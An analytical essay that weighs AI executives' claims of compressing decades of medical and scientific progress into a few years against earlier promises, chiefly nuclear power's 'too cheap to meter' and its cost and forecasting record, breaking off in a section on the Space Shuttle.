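# Earlier promises of rapid progress from nuclear power, medicine, nanotechnology and AI, and what they say about AI claims today

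## What it means to promise decades of progress in a few years

Since the mid-twentieth century, scientists, officials and company heads have repeatedly promised that a new technology would bring decades of progress within a few years. They made such promises about nuclear power, the war on cancer, the Human Genome Project, nanotechnology and early research on artificial intelligence (AI). Leaders of the largest AI companies now make similar promises about medicine, science and the price of intelligence. Their wording and the conditions they attach vary considerably.

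### The present claims

The best-known version of this promise comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that AI would give biology and medicine the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which he called the "compressed 21st century". The 5 to 10 years would begin with the arrival of what he calls powerful AI, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which he thought could come as early as 2026 or take much longer. The essay describes a world in which everything goes right, and he warns that all of it could easily be wrong.

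Amodei restated both halves of the claim in 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he again wrote that powerful AI might be one to two years away, or considerably further. On 23 September, he predicted that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years, or by 2031 to 2036 (Mion, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*). The 2024 essay's aggressive timeline of 7 to 12 years ends in the same years. The end date has therefore not slipped, at least if each period began when he made the prediction, but there is no end date yet if the periods begin only when powerful AI arrives.

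Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research organisation Forethought, make a broader claim in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They think technology will more likely than not advance by at least a century's worth within a decade. That decade begins when AI systems can collectively do about as much research as all human researchers, which they expect within twenty years. They also assume that developers keep scaling AI up and do not agree to slow down. In a newsletter post with the same title, Forethought states the claim with fewer qualifications, saying that the accelerated decade is "what we should expect to see" and may well begin before the end of the 2020s.

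Demis Hassabis co-founded Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins. In April 2025 an interviewer from the American television programme *60 Minutes* asked him about an end to all disease. "Maybe within the next decade or so," he answered, according to Business Today's *AI could eradicate all disease in just 10 years* (2025). He was thinking of drug design. Designing one drug takes ten years and billions of dollars, he said in CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*, and AI might cut the time to months or even weeks. Two days after the broadcast he wrote a post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *AI Could Cure All Diseases In 10 Years*, saying that AI might "perhaps one day" solve all disease, without repeating the ten-year estimate.

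In October 2026 he was firmer about AI than about medicine. In Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, he estimated that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was two to three years away, down from his earlier estimate of three to five. By AGI he means a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain. On curing cancer, he said he saw "hard things, but not impossible things".

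Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, has borrowed the phrase "too cheap to meter" from the early years of nuclear power. *Too cheap to meter?* (Stark, 2024) quotes him as saying in May 2024 that everyone should hope for a world where intelligence is too cheap to meter. In June 2025, he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that this was "well within grasp". At a BlackRock infrastructure summit in March 2026, he predicted that people would buy intelligence from OpenAI "on a meter". The meter would count tokens, the small units of text that a language model reads and writes, according to Tech Newsday's *AI could be sold like electricity on a usage meter* (2026). Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* reports that he said at the same event that he still wanted intelligence to become too cheap to meter, but conceded that the phrase "didn't quite work" for energy.

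### The compression factor

A single ratio makes the claims about speed comparable. Take the years of ordinary progress that someone promises, and divide them by the years in which they promise it:

compression factor = years of ordinary progress ÷ years taken

Making a century of progress in a decade means moving ten times as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by replaying history from 1925 at that speed. In their version, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific comes in late 1925, and the first people walk on the Moon in mid-1929.

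| Claim | Ordinary progress | Time taken | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, slowest reading | 50 years | 10 years | 5 |
| Amodei, 100 years in 10 | 100 years | 10 years | 10 |
| Amodei, fastest reading | 100 years | 5 years | 20 |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | 100 years | 10 years | 10 |
| Altman, a decade in a year | 10 years | 1 year | 10 |
| Altman, a decade in a month | 10 years | 1 month | 120 |

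Amodei's two ranges allow a speedup of anywhere from 5 to 20 times. He probably intends the middle reading, since he bases it on a guess that powerful AI could speed up major biological discoveries at least tenfold. The claims in Altman's two rows are weaker than they look, because he writes "if we can do" a decade's research in a year or a month, and concludes only that the rate of progress would then be quite different.

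The ratio of progress to calendar time leaves out the length of the period, and a given ratio is harder to reach over a short period if some delays are fixed. Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, a factor of 100 to 200, but very sceptical of 100 years in one year, a factor of 100. His reason is that experiments and building equipment take a certain minimum time, however clever the people or machines in charge, although many of them can go on at once. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the unavoidable waiting adds up to four years and everything else runs a thousand times faster than today. A hundred years of progress then takes 4.1 years, a factor of about 24, while a thousand years takes five years, a factor of 200.

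The numerator of the fraction, "ordinary progress", is also hard to measure. It means what people would have achieved without the new technology, which nobody can observe once they have it. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that the next century would have gone at roughly the pace of the last. Amodei suggests extrapolating from the twentieth century or from the first two decades of the twenty-first. Both approaches are reasonable, but neither provides a way to score the result. Anyone who wants to check in 2036 whether medicine has made a century of progress will need a list, written beforehand, of what that progress would include.

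### What the figure counts

What a tenfold speed-up means depends on how progress is measured. The same decade could score very differently if we count scientific papers, inventions, treatments or years of life.

The number of papers is the easiest measure to increase and the least informative, because ten times as many papers need not contain ten times as many ideas. Research effort is no better a measure. In the growth model that MacAskill and Moorhouse use, total research effort has to rise about 600-fold over a decade to yield a century of progress, because easy discoveries are made first, later ones take more work, and researchers working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work. Measuring effort would therefore give a factor of 600 for a decade in which progress sped up by a factor of 10.

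Amodei bases his own argument on the rate of major discoveries. He estimates that biology produces about one a year, typically a broad tool such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, and that these few discoveries account for more than half of all progress in the field. He thinks that if they came ten times as often, most of the rest of the progress in biology and medicine would follow.

Promises about treatments involve testing drugs in patients as well as designing them. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei, says he imagines preventing or treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers. Each of those needs drugs or procedures that work in people. In Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026), Hassabis said it now takes about ten years to get from understanding a disease target to a drug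 on the market, with a success rate of around 10%. Those ten years include trials as well as design, which affects how to read his "months or maybe even weeks". If, again with invented numbers, design takes four of the ten years and AI cuts it to one month, design becomes 48 times faster. The patient still waits a little over six years instead of ten, which is only about 1.6 times faster. For the larger figure to apply to patients, trials would have to become faster too, or far fewer drugs would have to fail in them.

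Most people would care mainly about years of life, which are the slowest outcome to measure. AI for Less Suffering quotes a line from Amodei's essay saying that life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century, so doubling it again to 150 would be "on trend" for the compressed 21st century. Amodei admits in a footnote that people may not know within the 5 to 10 years whether this has happened. They could hardly know, because someone who is 75 in 2036 will not turn 150 until 2111.

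The broadest claim could come true without any progress in medicine. MacAskill and Moorhouse count overall technological progress, averaged across fields. They point out that mathematics, computer science, theoretical economics and simulation-heavy areas such as computational biology could supply a century's worth of development even if medicine stood still. Amodei's claim would then have failed completely. Both claims have a compression factor of 10, but treating them as predictions of the same future would badly mislead a patient.

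### Forecasts, goals, conditions and slogans

Not every promise can turn out false, but a dated forecast can, because it says that something will happen by a stated time. Hassabis's estimate for AGI is a dated forecast. Two to three years from October 2026 means October 2029 at the latest, and he has said roughly what he means by AGI. The forecast can therefore be checked then, although people will argue over whether a given system has the full cognitive range of a brain.

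A programme goal is a target that directs effort and money, and the people who set it need not think it likely. Isomorphic Labs, the drug-design company that Hassabis runs, has the mission to "Solve All Disease". NDTV Profit's *Can AI Solve All Disease?* reports that the company raised $5 billion in November 2026 to pursue it. If some diseases remain in 2040, adopting that mission will not in itself have been a false prediction, though investors and patients may feel that they heard one.

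Amodei's 2024 prediction is conditional, so scoring it means checking both whether powerful AI arrived and whether the predicted progress followed. If powerful AI arrived in 2035, his window would close between 2040 and 2045, and widespread disease in 2036 would not be evidence against him. If it never arrived, the prediction could never be tested. This is a fair way to reason about an uncertain technology, but a reader who remembers "5 to 10 years" and forgets the condition has a different claim in mind.

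"Too cheap to meter" is a slogan with no date, price or quantity. Altman makes a more definite, testable claim in the same essay, where he expects the cost of intelligence to eventually fall to near the cost of electricity. That claim is somewhat inconsistent with the slogan, because electricity is metered.

One kind of claim can turn into another as people retell it. Business Today's headline gives a timeline of ten years for ending disease, whereas Hassabis's post says only "one day". A single speaker may also make more than one kind of claim. Amodei's essay, as quoted in AI for Less Suffering, describes 20% annual economic growth in the developing world as a "dream scenario" and "perhaps a goal to aim for", which is much softer than his prediction for biology a few pages earlier. It therefore makes sense to classify each sentence separately, since labelling everything Amodei says a "forecast"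 would attribute predictions to him that he didn't make, and labelling it all "vision" would overlook the ones he did.

### Four stages at which to score a promise

Even a forecast with a clear date can leave open which of four stages the technology must reach by then. A technology reaches its technical milestone when it first does what its designers built it to do. It may or may not then become cheap enough for its intended users. Deployment is its spread into ordinary use, and the outcome is the benefit people expected, such as lower bills or fewer deaths. Years or decades can separate these stages, and critics and defenders of the same promise often disagree only because one side judges it by the first stage and the other by the last.

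AlphaFold has succeeded at three stages (the technical milestone, cost and deployment) but not yet at the fourth, new medicines. In 2020, DeepMind's system effectively solved the problem of predicting a protein's shape from its sequence. DeepMind then put some 200 million predicted structures in a free database, and Hassabis told Fortune in February 2026 that more than three million researchers use AlphaFold. He also hoped that Isomorphic, which grew out of AlphaFold, would start moving towards clinical trials by the end of the year. In October, CzechCrunch's *Vede je jeden z otců AI* reported that the company, in its fifth year, had not yet tested a drug on people. On Hassabis's own ten-year average, a company founded in 2021 would bring its first drug to market around 2031, so Isomorphic has not broken a promise.

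The price of AI shows how the second stage can mislead on its own. Willison (2025) quotes Altman's estimate that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months. MacAskill and Moorhouse report a comparable fall. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04. Altman adds, however, that lower prices lead to much more use. Total spending can therefore rise even as the unit price falls. If the price of a token drops by a factor of 10 and a firm uses 20 times as many tokens, its bill doubles.

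For any past promise, the useful questions are who promised what, to whom, by when, and what arrived when. The audience matters because it affects the wording. Altman described his metered utility at a summit on infrastructure, while Hassabis gave his timeline of a decade to a television interviewer. The last two answers give the lag, the time between the promised date and the date of arrival, and each of the four stages can have its own. For example, a reactor may produce power on schedule while the lower electricity bills promised with it never arrive.

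The AI claims about disease have deadlines of 2031 or later, so nobody can score them yet. People therefore turn to a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to a new one for their results to inform a forecast. If most promises of this size came true decades late, or only at the first stage, that is some reason to expect the same of the next one before looking at its details. The strength of that reason depends on how similar the cases are.

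## Nuclear power worked but did not become cheap

The phrase "too cheap to meter", which Sam Altman has borrowed for AI, comes from a speech Lewis Strauss gave to science writers in New York on 16 September 1954. Strauss chaired the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency that ran the American nuclear weapons programme and oversaw civilian reactor research. The country had no commercial nuclear plant at the time. The first, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, began sending power to the grid about three years later, in December 1957, according to the Atlantic Council's *Is power ever too cheap to meter?* (2018). Reactors have supplied electricity ever since, but the promises about their cost and number turned out much worse.

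Strauss was an enthusiast rather than an engineer. According to Power Magazine's *Too Dumb to Meter, Part 4*, an extract from a book by Kennedy Maize, he had hoped to study physics but sold shoes for the family firm instead, and later made a fortune in investment banking. President Eisenhower appointed him in 1953 to turn the AEC towards civilian uses. On 30 August 1954, seventeen days before the speech, Eisenhower signed a law that loosened the government's monopoly on nuclear technology. Private companies could now enter the field, but the electricity industry had so far shown no interest in investing.

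### What Strauss promised

Strauss predicted that "our children" would have electricity too cheap to meter in their homes. They would know of great regional famines only from history, and would travel at great speed and with little danger over and under the seas and through the air. They would also live far longer than his generation, as disease declined and scientists learned what causes ageing.

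Strauss set no date for any of this. The phrase "15 short years" in the same passage seems to refer to the fifteen years just past, because physicists had discovered fission (the splitting of heavy atoms, which powers reactors) at the end of 1938. The Atlantic Council article rearranges the quotation to put the fifteen years after cheap electricity, which makes them look like a deadline. Strauss, who died in 1974, came closer to a date several days later on the radio programme *Meet the Press*, where he said that the day might be "close at hand" and that he hoped to live to see it.

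Strauss also told the science writers that he was speaking for himself. In *"Too Cheap to Meter": A History of the Phrase*, Thomas Wellock, historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, quotes him as saying that a serious governmental body ought not to indulge in predictions, but that "as a person" he had no such inhibition. Strictly speaking, the phrase was his own prediction, with no date attached, and not an AEC forecast. But few listeners could have separated his view from the AEC's, since people only asked him about the future of electricity because of his job.

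Strauss's less famous predictions did somewhat better. Branko Terzic argues in the Atlantic Council article that much of what Strauss forecast had come true by 2018: famines of the kind known in 1954 had passed, people travelled faster and farther, and health was generally better. That assessment is generous, since the deadliest famine of the century began in China about five years after the speech. American life expectancy has risen from about 70 to about 79, a real gain but hardly a lifespan "far longer than ours". Nuclear reactors had little to do with these changes.

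### Fission or fusion

Defenders of nuclear power have long argued that Strauss was talking about fusion, the joining of light atoms, which still produces no commercial electricity. Donald Hintz, chairman of the Nuclear Energy Institute, repeated this argument in 2003 and complained that the quotation had plagued his industry since its early days. The Atomic Industrial Forum gave the fullest version in 1980. Strauss championed Project Sherwood, the AEC's secret fusion programme, but could not mention it in public, so he might have deliberately left out the source of his cheap electricity. Strauss's son, former AEC staff and a biographer all supported this reading.

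Wellock found no evidence in Strauss's papers that he meant fusion. The staff's suggestions for the speech concerned the existing reactor programme, including Shippingport, and in the speech Strauss discussed the discovery of fission and the economics of fission power. When reporters on *Meet the Press* asked him about "commercial power from atomic piles" (a pile was an early name for a fission reactor), he repeated that his children and grandchildren would have power too cheap to meter. When he revealed the fusion programme in August 1955, he stressed that fusion power was a very distant prospect.

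Secrecy could explain why Strauss didn't mention fusion in the speech, but he gave the same prediction on the radio when asked about fission, so he almost certainly meant fission.

### The people who sold electricity did not believe it

Utilities disliked Strauss's phrase "too cheap to meter". The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called it "a myth", and the trade magazine *Electrical World* called it a "delusion" that would make bills harder to explain to customers. James Ramey, a former AEC commissioner, later said that nobody had taken Strauss very seriously. Wellock thinks Ramey was probably right about the industry, although the public had heard the prediction from better-known people. William Laurence, a science reporter at the *New York Times*, wrote that within a decade nuclear fuel would probably be so cheap that only hydroelectric power could compete.

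Earlier studies gave the utilities good reason for doubt. Makhijani and Saleska (1996), in *The Nuclear Power Deception*, reviewed government and industry studies from the 1940s and 1950s and found none that expected cheap nuclear power in the near future. Both are critics of nuclear power, but the documents they quote are clear. A 1948 AEC report, written by the physicists Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer among others, warned Congress against "unwarranted optimism". In December 1950 C. G. Suits of General Electric, which later sold reactors, said that nuclear power was "expensive power, not cheap power as the public has been led to believe". Four groups of companies concluded in 1953 that nobody could build a reactor in the very near future that would cover its costs from electricity sales alone.

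Opinion inside the AEC varied. According to Time, commissioner Eugene Zuckert told the American Chemical Society that scientists had thought economic atomic power was ten or fifteen years away, but that it now seemed closer. "Economic" meant able to compete with coal, a much more modest goal than "too cheap to meter."

Officials also had political reasons to sound hopeful. Another commissioner, Thomas Murray, said in 1953 that peaceful uses of the atom added to America's "propaganda capital" against the Soviet Union. Makhijani and Saleska conclude that Cold War propaganda, more than economics, drove the rush to build a commercial plant. That would explain why public statements differed so much from internal studies, though it doesn't show that Strauss disbelieved what he said.

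### Free fuel would have saved little

The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating had a specific objection: fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. A reactor replaces the coal and the boiler. The customer still has to pay for the turbines and generators, the power lines, the local network, the repair crews and the office that sends out the bills. Cheaper fuel can therefore save only so much:

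saving on the bill = fuel's share of the bill × fall in the price of fuel

Makhijani (2004) estimates that if fuel had been free, electricity would still have cost households and small businesses 85% as much, and the largest industrial users 60% as much. Terzic considers a hypothetical system in which every plant is nuclear. He assumes that generation makes up 40% of the customer's bill, and that nuclear fuel and other running costs that vary with output make up 4 to 5% of the cost of generation. Those running costs would therefore be 1.6 to 2% of the bill.

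| What becomes free | Share of the bill | A $10 bill falls to |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel, for a household (Makhijani) | 15% | $8.50 |
| Fuel, for the largest industrial users (Makhijani) | 40% | $6.00 |
| Nuclear fuel and variable costs (Atlantic Council, assumed) | 1.6–2% | $9.80–$9.84 |
| All power generation (Atlantic Council, assumed) | 40% | $6.00 |

The last row is the strongest evidence against Strauss's claim. On Terzic's assumptions, a household would still have paid $6 out of every $10 of its electricity bill even if power stations had cost nothing to build, fuel or run.

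Morehouse (1954), in *Regularization of Business Investment in the Electric Utility Industry*, wrote that utilities needed between $3 and $7 of plant for each dollar of yearly revenue, and that such plant often lasted 35 to 40 years. If a utility had $4 of plant per dollar of revenue, paid investors 6% a year and wrote the plant off over 40 years, it would need 24 cents of each dollar of revenue for investors and 10 cents for depreciation, about a third of its revenue, before buying any fuel. With $6 of plant, the total would be 51 cents.

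In *Atomic Power and Energy Resource Planning*, the economist Richard Tybout (1957) gave Congress a cost breakdown for nuclear power. He started from a price of $18.10 for a pound of uranium metal, which contains about 9.7 million kilowatt-hours of energy. He assumed that reactors could eventually use a third of the metal and that power plants would turn 30% of the heat into electricity, so a pound would yield about 970,000 kilowatt-hours. The uranium metal for each kilowatt-hour would then cost 0.0187 mills (a mill is a tenth of a cent), about a quarter of one per cent of the 7 to 10 mills he expected generation to cost in total. Tybout thought the price of the metal could rise a hundredfold without seriously harming the economics of nuclear power.

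The raw material for nuclear fuel was almost free, which is probably the best argument for Strauss's optimism, but the other costs are probably the best argument against it. Turning the material into fuel elements and reprocessing them afterwards cost more, and fixed costs, mainly the cost of the plant, made up half to two-thirds of the total. A utility has to pay fixed costs whether or not the reactor runs. Tybout warned that official projections were based on plants producing 70 to 80% of their maximum output. If the lifetime average was 55%, each kilowatt-hour would cost about 20% more.

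Terzic reads "too cheap to meter" more charitably, as a description of how customers would pay rather than how much. In 1954 New York did not meter household water, and people paid a flat charge for it. Strauss himself made the comparison with water on the radio. A utility whose costs are mostly fixed might reasonably charge a flat fee for electricity too, and that fee need not be small.

But electricity is harder to supply without meters than water is. Morehouse points out that utilities can't store electricity in commercial quantities, so they have to build enough plant to meet the highest demand, which depends on how much customers use at once. Customers without meters would have little reason to limit their use, so peak demand would rise and utilities would need more plant. Cheap uranium does not reduce the cost of that plant.

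### The forecasts for the year 2000

The AEC's official forecasts should be tested more strictly than Strauss's phrase because they gave dates and quantities. In the 1950s they were fairly cautious about cost. AEC projections from March 1957, reproduced by Tybout, showed every nuclear plant opening before 1960 as more expensive than a new conventional one. Later plants were expected to match conventional ones on cost, starting in regions where coal was expensive.

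Optimism about how much nuclear capacity would be built came later. In March 1967 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) doubled the capacity forecast it had made five years earlier, and within a few years the new figures were out of date too. In February 1974 the AEC published *Nuclear power growth, 1974-2000*. Oak Ridge National Laboratory later gave the report's lowest figures as 230 gigawatts of American nuclear capacity by 1985 and 850 by 2000. A large reactor produces roughly one gigawatt, so even the low forecast meant about 850 large reactors.

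The United States eventually built about 100 gigawatts of nuclear capacity, according to Makhijani and Saleska. The lowest official forecast for 2000 was more than eight times that.

The forecast far exceeded what utilities had built or ordered. On 31 March 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission counted 44 licensed reactors with a capacity of 26 gigawatts, 54 under construction and 109 on order, for a total of 198 gigawatts. Reaching the forecast 850 gigawatts would have required about 650 more that no utility had yet ordered, and builders would have had to finish one large reactor about every twelve days until the end of the century. Utilities cancelled 121 reactors after 1974, having already spent about $44 billion on them in 1990 dollars.

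Officials began lowering their forecasts almost at once. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* (Davis, 2019) notes that the AEC's successor in energy research, the Energy Research and Development Administration, did not have the same focus on promoting nuclear power. In 1975 the new agency cut the low forecast for nuclear capacity in 2000 from 850 gigawatts to 625, which was still about six times the actual figure.

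Forecasts of nuclear power's share of electricity failed by a smaller margin. *Power Produced by Nuclear Fission Reactors* (1974) put that share at about 5% in the United States and reported an estimate that nuclear would match or exceed fossil fuels by 2000. In 2000 nuclear power supplied about 20% and fossil fuels about 70%. Nuclear still supplies a substantial share, a little under a fifth. Its share of electricity is larger than its share of generating capacity because reactors run most of the time.

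International forecasters made a similar mistake over a much shorter period. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, expected world capacity to grow from 92 gigawatts in 1975 to nearly 250 in 1980. It reached roughly 135. Since a reactor takes more than five years to plan and build, most of the expected plants must already have been planned or under construction when the forecast was made. The forecasters overestimated both how quickly builders would finish those plants and how many new orders would follow.

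### The bargain plants of the 1960s

Nuclear power looked cheap for a few years because General Electric and Westinghouse sold reactors at a loss after direct federal subsidies for building them ended in 1962. Several contracts were "turnkey" deals, in which the manufacturer built the whole plant for a fixed price and handed it over ready to run. A General Electric vice-president later explained that without orders from utilities, a competing technology would probably have overtaken the company's.

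The strategy brought in customers. Time magazine wrote that commercial nuclear power had "gone critical" after manufacturers won three large contracts in eight months. Between 1963 and 1967, by Makhijani and Saleska's count, utilities ordered about 45% of the nuclear capacity America would eventually have.

General Electric and Westinghouse were willing to sell reactors at a loss, so their fixed prices gave buyers little idea of what a reactor cost. Utilities that ordered later, without a fixed price, had to pay the actual cost. *The Dollars and Cents of Nuclear Power*, an article in the 1970s activist magazine Science for the People, gives the example of Millstone Two in Connecticut, which was budgeted at $186 million and cost $418 million. General inflation accounts for some of that difference. According to the magazine, estimates had generally been too low by a factor of two to three.

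### What the cost studies found

Researchers disagree about how to measure the rise in costs. Many use the overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if its builders finished it in one night and so paid no interest on borrowed money. This makes plants from different decades easier to compare, but it leaves out interest, which is much of what delay adds to the cost. If a plant has an overnight cost of $1 billion, spent evenly over the construction period with money borrowed at 10%, it costs about $1.3 billion if construction takes five years and $1.7 billion if it takes ten.

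France should have been able to keep nuclear costs down because it had one state-owned utility, standard designs, stable regulation and fairly short construction times. Reactors came to supply about three-quarters of its electricity. In *The Costs of the French Nuclear Scale-up*, Arnulf Grubler (2010) used public records of the utility's spending to estimate each reactor's cost. He found that the cost per unit of capacity rose substantially in real terms as the programme went on, which he called "negative learning".

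*Revisiting the Cost Escalation Curse of Nuclear Power* (Lina Escobar Rangel and François Lévêque, 2015) used better data on construction costs, which the French state auditor had published in 2012, and concluded that earlier work had overestimated the increase. Costs still rose, largely because France moved to bigger reactors, but builders saved money when they built the same type of reactor again.

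In *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (2016), Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all reactors ever built. Costs had risen sharply in the United States, risen much more slowly in several other countries, and fallen in South Korea. They concluded that nuclear technology has no built-in tendency to become more expensive.

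Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Grubler replied in 2017 that the data could not support this. Overnight costs leave out interest, so they make slow projects look cheaper than they were. The study also included early demonstration and turnkey plants, whose prices are a poor guide to later commercial costs. Much of the good news depended on the South Korean figures, which came from the industry and had not been independently audited.

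Both sides have a point. Lovering and her colleagues need only one well-documented country with falling costs to show that increases are not inevitable, and South Korea may be that country. But overnight cost excludes interest, which a utility has to pay, so a fall in overnight cost is not enough to show that nuclear power became cheaper.

In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) went through American cost records item by item to find which parts of a plant had become more expensive and why. Later plants of a given design tended to cost more than the first, whereas manufacturers expect costs to fall with practice. More than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, rather than reactor hardware. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than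 doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of the increase.

### Regulation and the other suspects

Nuclear power's supporters often blame regulators for its high cost. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, American plants already under construction had to meet new requirements, and changing a half-built plant is expensive. The timing is consistent with the supporters' explanation, and the requirements certainly raised costs.

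Critics answer that the first plants were cheap partly because they left safety problems unsolved. Makhijani and Saleska report that the AEC's own safety advisers worried about what would happen if a reactor lost its cooling water, but that these worries received full attention only in the early 1970s, after utilities had placed dozens of orders. If so, some of the later increase in cost was for safety work that the first buyers should have paid for. Both accounts can be true, because a necessary rule can cost far more if regulators write it after construction has begun.

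But regulation can't be the whole explanation. France had stable rules and its costs still rose, though less than Grubler first thought. Much of the American increase that Eash-Gates and colleagues traced came from the way contractors organised work on site. Some of that disorganisation may have come from changing rules, so the two causes are hard to separate fully.

Slower growth in electricity demand explains the cancelled reactors better than it explains the high cost of the finished ones. Electricity use had grown quickly for decades, and utilities ordered reactors on the assumption that this growth would continue. When it slowed in the 1970s, they no longer needed the plants. Science for the People quotes a 1977 admission by *Electrical World* that "almost all future nuclear additions have been rescheduled". The slowdown explains why America has 100 gigawatts of nuclear capacity and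 not 850, but it helps explain the cost of the finished reactors only in that builders who lost later orders also lost the chance to improve with practice.

High interest rates in the late 1970s and early 1980s made nuclear plants much more expensive, especially those already behind schedule. But the overnight cost, which excludes interest, also rose steeply in the United States, so plants there would have been expensive even without high interest rates.

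The remaining suspects are construction on site and the lack of standard designs. American utilities ordered from several manufacturers, hired different engineering firms and often asked for their own modifications. Each project then became partly a first attempt. A factory can correct a mistake before making the next thousand units, whereas workers on a reactor site may be pouring concrete to a drawing that nobody will use again. (A later section compares nuclear power's learning rate with those of factory-made technologies.)

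South Korea's experience fits this explanation. Its state-owned utility built a small number of designs repeatedly, with many of the same firms and a steady flow of orders, and reported falling costs. Those costs were not audited, which weakens the evidence. But it still has some value, because Korean builders also completed four reactors in the United Arab Emirates between 2020 and 2024, only about three years late, which is good by recent standards.

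Recent Western projects have run years late, and some have cost far more than planned. The two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia were originally expected to cost $14 billion and open in 2016 and 2017. They opened in 2023 and 2024 and cost more than $30 billion. Finland's Olkiluoto 3 went into regular operation in 2023, fourteen years late. France's Flamanville 3 first supplied the grid in December 2024, twelve years late and at about four times its original budget.

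Interest rates were low for most of these plants' construction, so expensive borrowing cannot have been the main problem. A standard design was not enough to keep costs down either. Vogtle used one that American regulators had already certified, but no American crew had ever built it, and much of the supply chain had disappeared during the decades without orders. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that labour productivity at recent plants was up to thirteen times lower than the industry had expected.

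The best-supported explanation therefore combines several causes. Large reactors are complicated to build on site, and costs seem to fall only when experienced crews repeat the same design under stable rules. The United States has rarely met those conditions. Tighter regulation raised costs further there, but a country that relaxed its rules would still have to train crews and keep ordering the same plant to lower costs.

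### The targets of the 2020s

Governments are again making large promises about nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump signed orders that aim to raise American capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050, and to have ten new large reactors under construction by 2030. More than thirty countries have endorsed a goal of tripling world nuclear capacity between 2020 and 2050.

These are programme goals, not forecasts, and they are more modest than the plans of 1974. The American target requires adding about 12 gigawatts a year, compared with the 31 implied by the AEC's low forecast. That is still one large reactor a month. The United States has finished two in the past decade, and it did not start either of them recently.

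The American orders can't be checked until 2030, and then only on whether construction has begun. The targets for 2050 are set in gigawatts, so they could all be met without lowering any household's electricity bill.

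## Why some working technologies miss their promises on cost and use

In April 1954, five months before Lewis Strauss predicted electricity too cheap to meter, Bell Laboratories in New Jersey demonstrated the first practical silicon solar cell. Reactors were supplying power on a large scale within twenty years, while solar cells stayed too expensive for almost anything except satellites. Since then solar panels, but not reactors, have become extremely cheap. Both technologies worked in the 1950s, so the difference must come from what happened afterwards, when manufacturers tried to cut costs and customers decided whether to buy.

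### Costs fall with practice

Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, noticed in 1936 that aeroplanes became cheaper at a regular rate as factories built more of them. Wright's law puts the pattern into a formula:

c = c₀(x/x₀)^(−b)

Here x₀ is the number of units manufacturers have made so far, and c₀ is the current cost of one unit. When the total reaches x, a unit will cost c. The exponent b determines how fast the cost falls. Each doubling of the total multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), and *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) defines the learning rate as 1 − 2^(−b). *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) reports Wright's finding that each doubling reduced the cost of aircraft to about 80% of its previous level. This corresponds to a learning rate of about 20% and a b of about 0.32.

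If cost falls 20% each time the total number of units built doubles, ten doublings cut it by about 89%, since 0.8¹⁰ is about 0.11. But ten doublings multiply the total by 1,024. A firm that has made 100 gadgets would have to bring its total to about 102,000. The world has built roughly 600 power reactors, and ten more doublings would take the total past 600,000.

How long this takes depends on sales. Ten doublings take about 21 years if the total ever made grows by 40% a year, and about a century if it grows by 7%. Anyone who promises that a new product will be cheap within a few years is therefore also promising that people will buy very large numbers of it before it is cheap. Some costs also fall slowly. Wright found that spending on raw materials dropped by only about 5% per doubling.

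It is harder to show that practice causes costs to fall. Production of a successful technology often grows by a steady percentage each year. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows that Wright's law then gives much the same forecasts as a simple trend over time. Causation can also run the other way, because people buy more of a thing when it gets cheaper. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) cite a test from the Second World War, when governments ordered weapons because they needed them, not because the price had dropped. Growing experience and the passage of time contributed about equally to the fall in costs. If that holds more widely, production subsidies cause only part of the improvement that follows them.

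*Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) applies Wright's law to fusion plants. Engineers who use the law this way have to assume a learning rate, because nobody has built a fusion plant yet. That assumption is risky, since American nuclear plants became more expensive as builders gained experience.

### Four promises with figures attached

NASA expected the Space Shuttle, a reusable winged spacecraft, to make spaceflight routine. According to the National Space Society's *The Space Shuttle Decision*, the NASA official George Mueller set a goal in 1969 of $1 million to $2.5 million a flight, compared with $185 million for a Saturn V Moon rocket. He had some reason for optimism because individual X-15 rocket planes could fly three times a month, although they never came close to orbital speed.

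By the early 1970s, NASA was promising that the Space Shuttle would fly 48 times a year at about $15 million per flight, according to the policy researcher Roger Pielke in Michigan Public's *Shuttle legacy grand though not what was planned* (2011). The Shuttle flew about four times a year, at an average cost of about $1.5 billion per flight.

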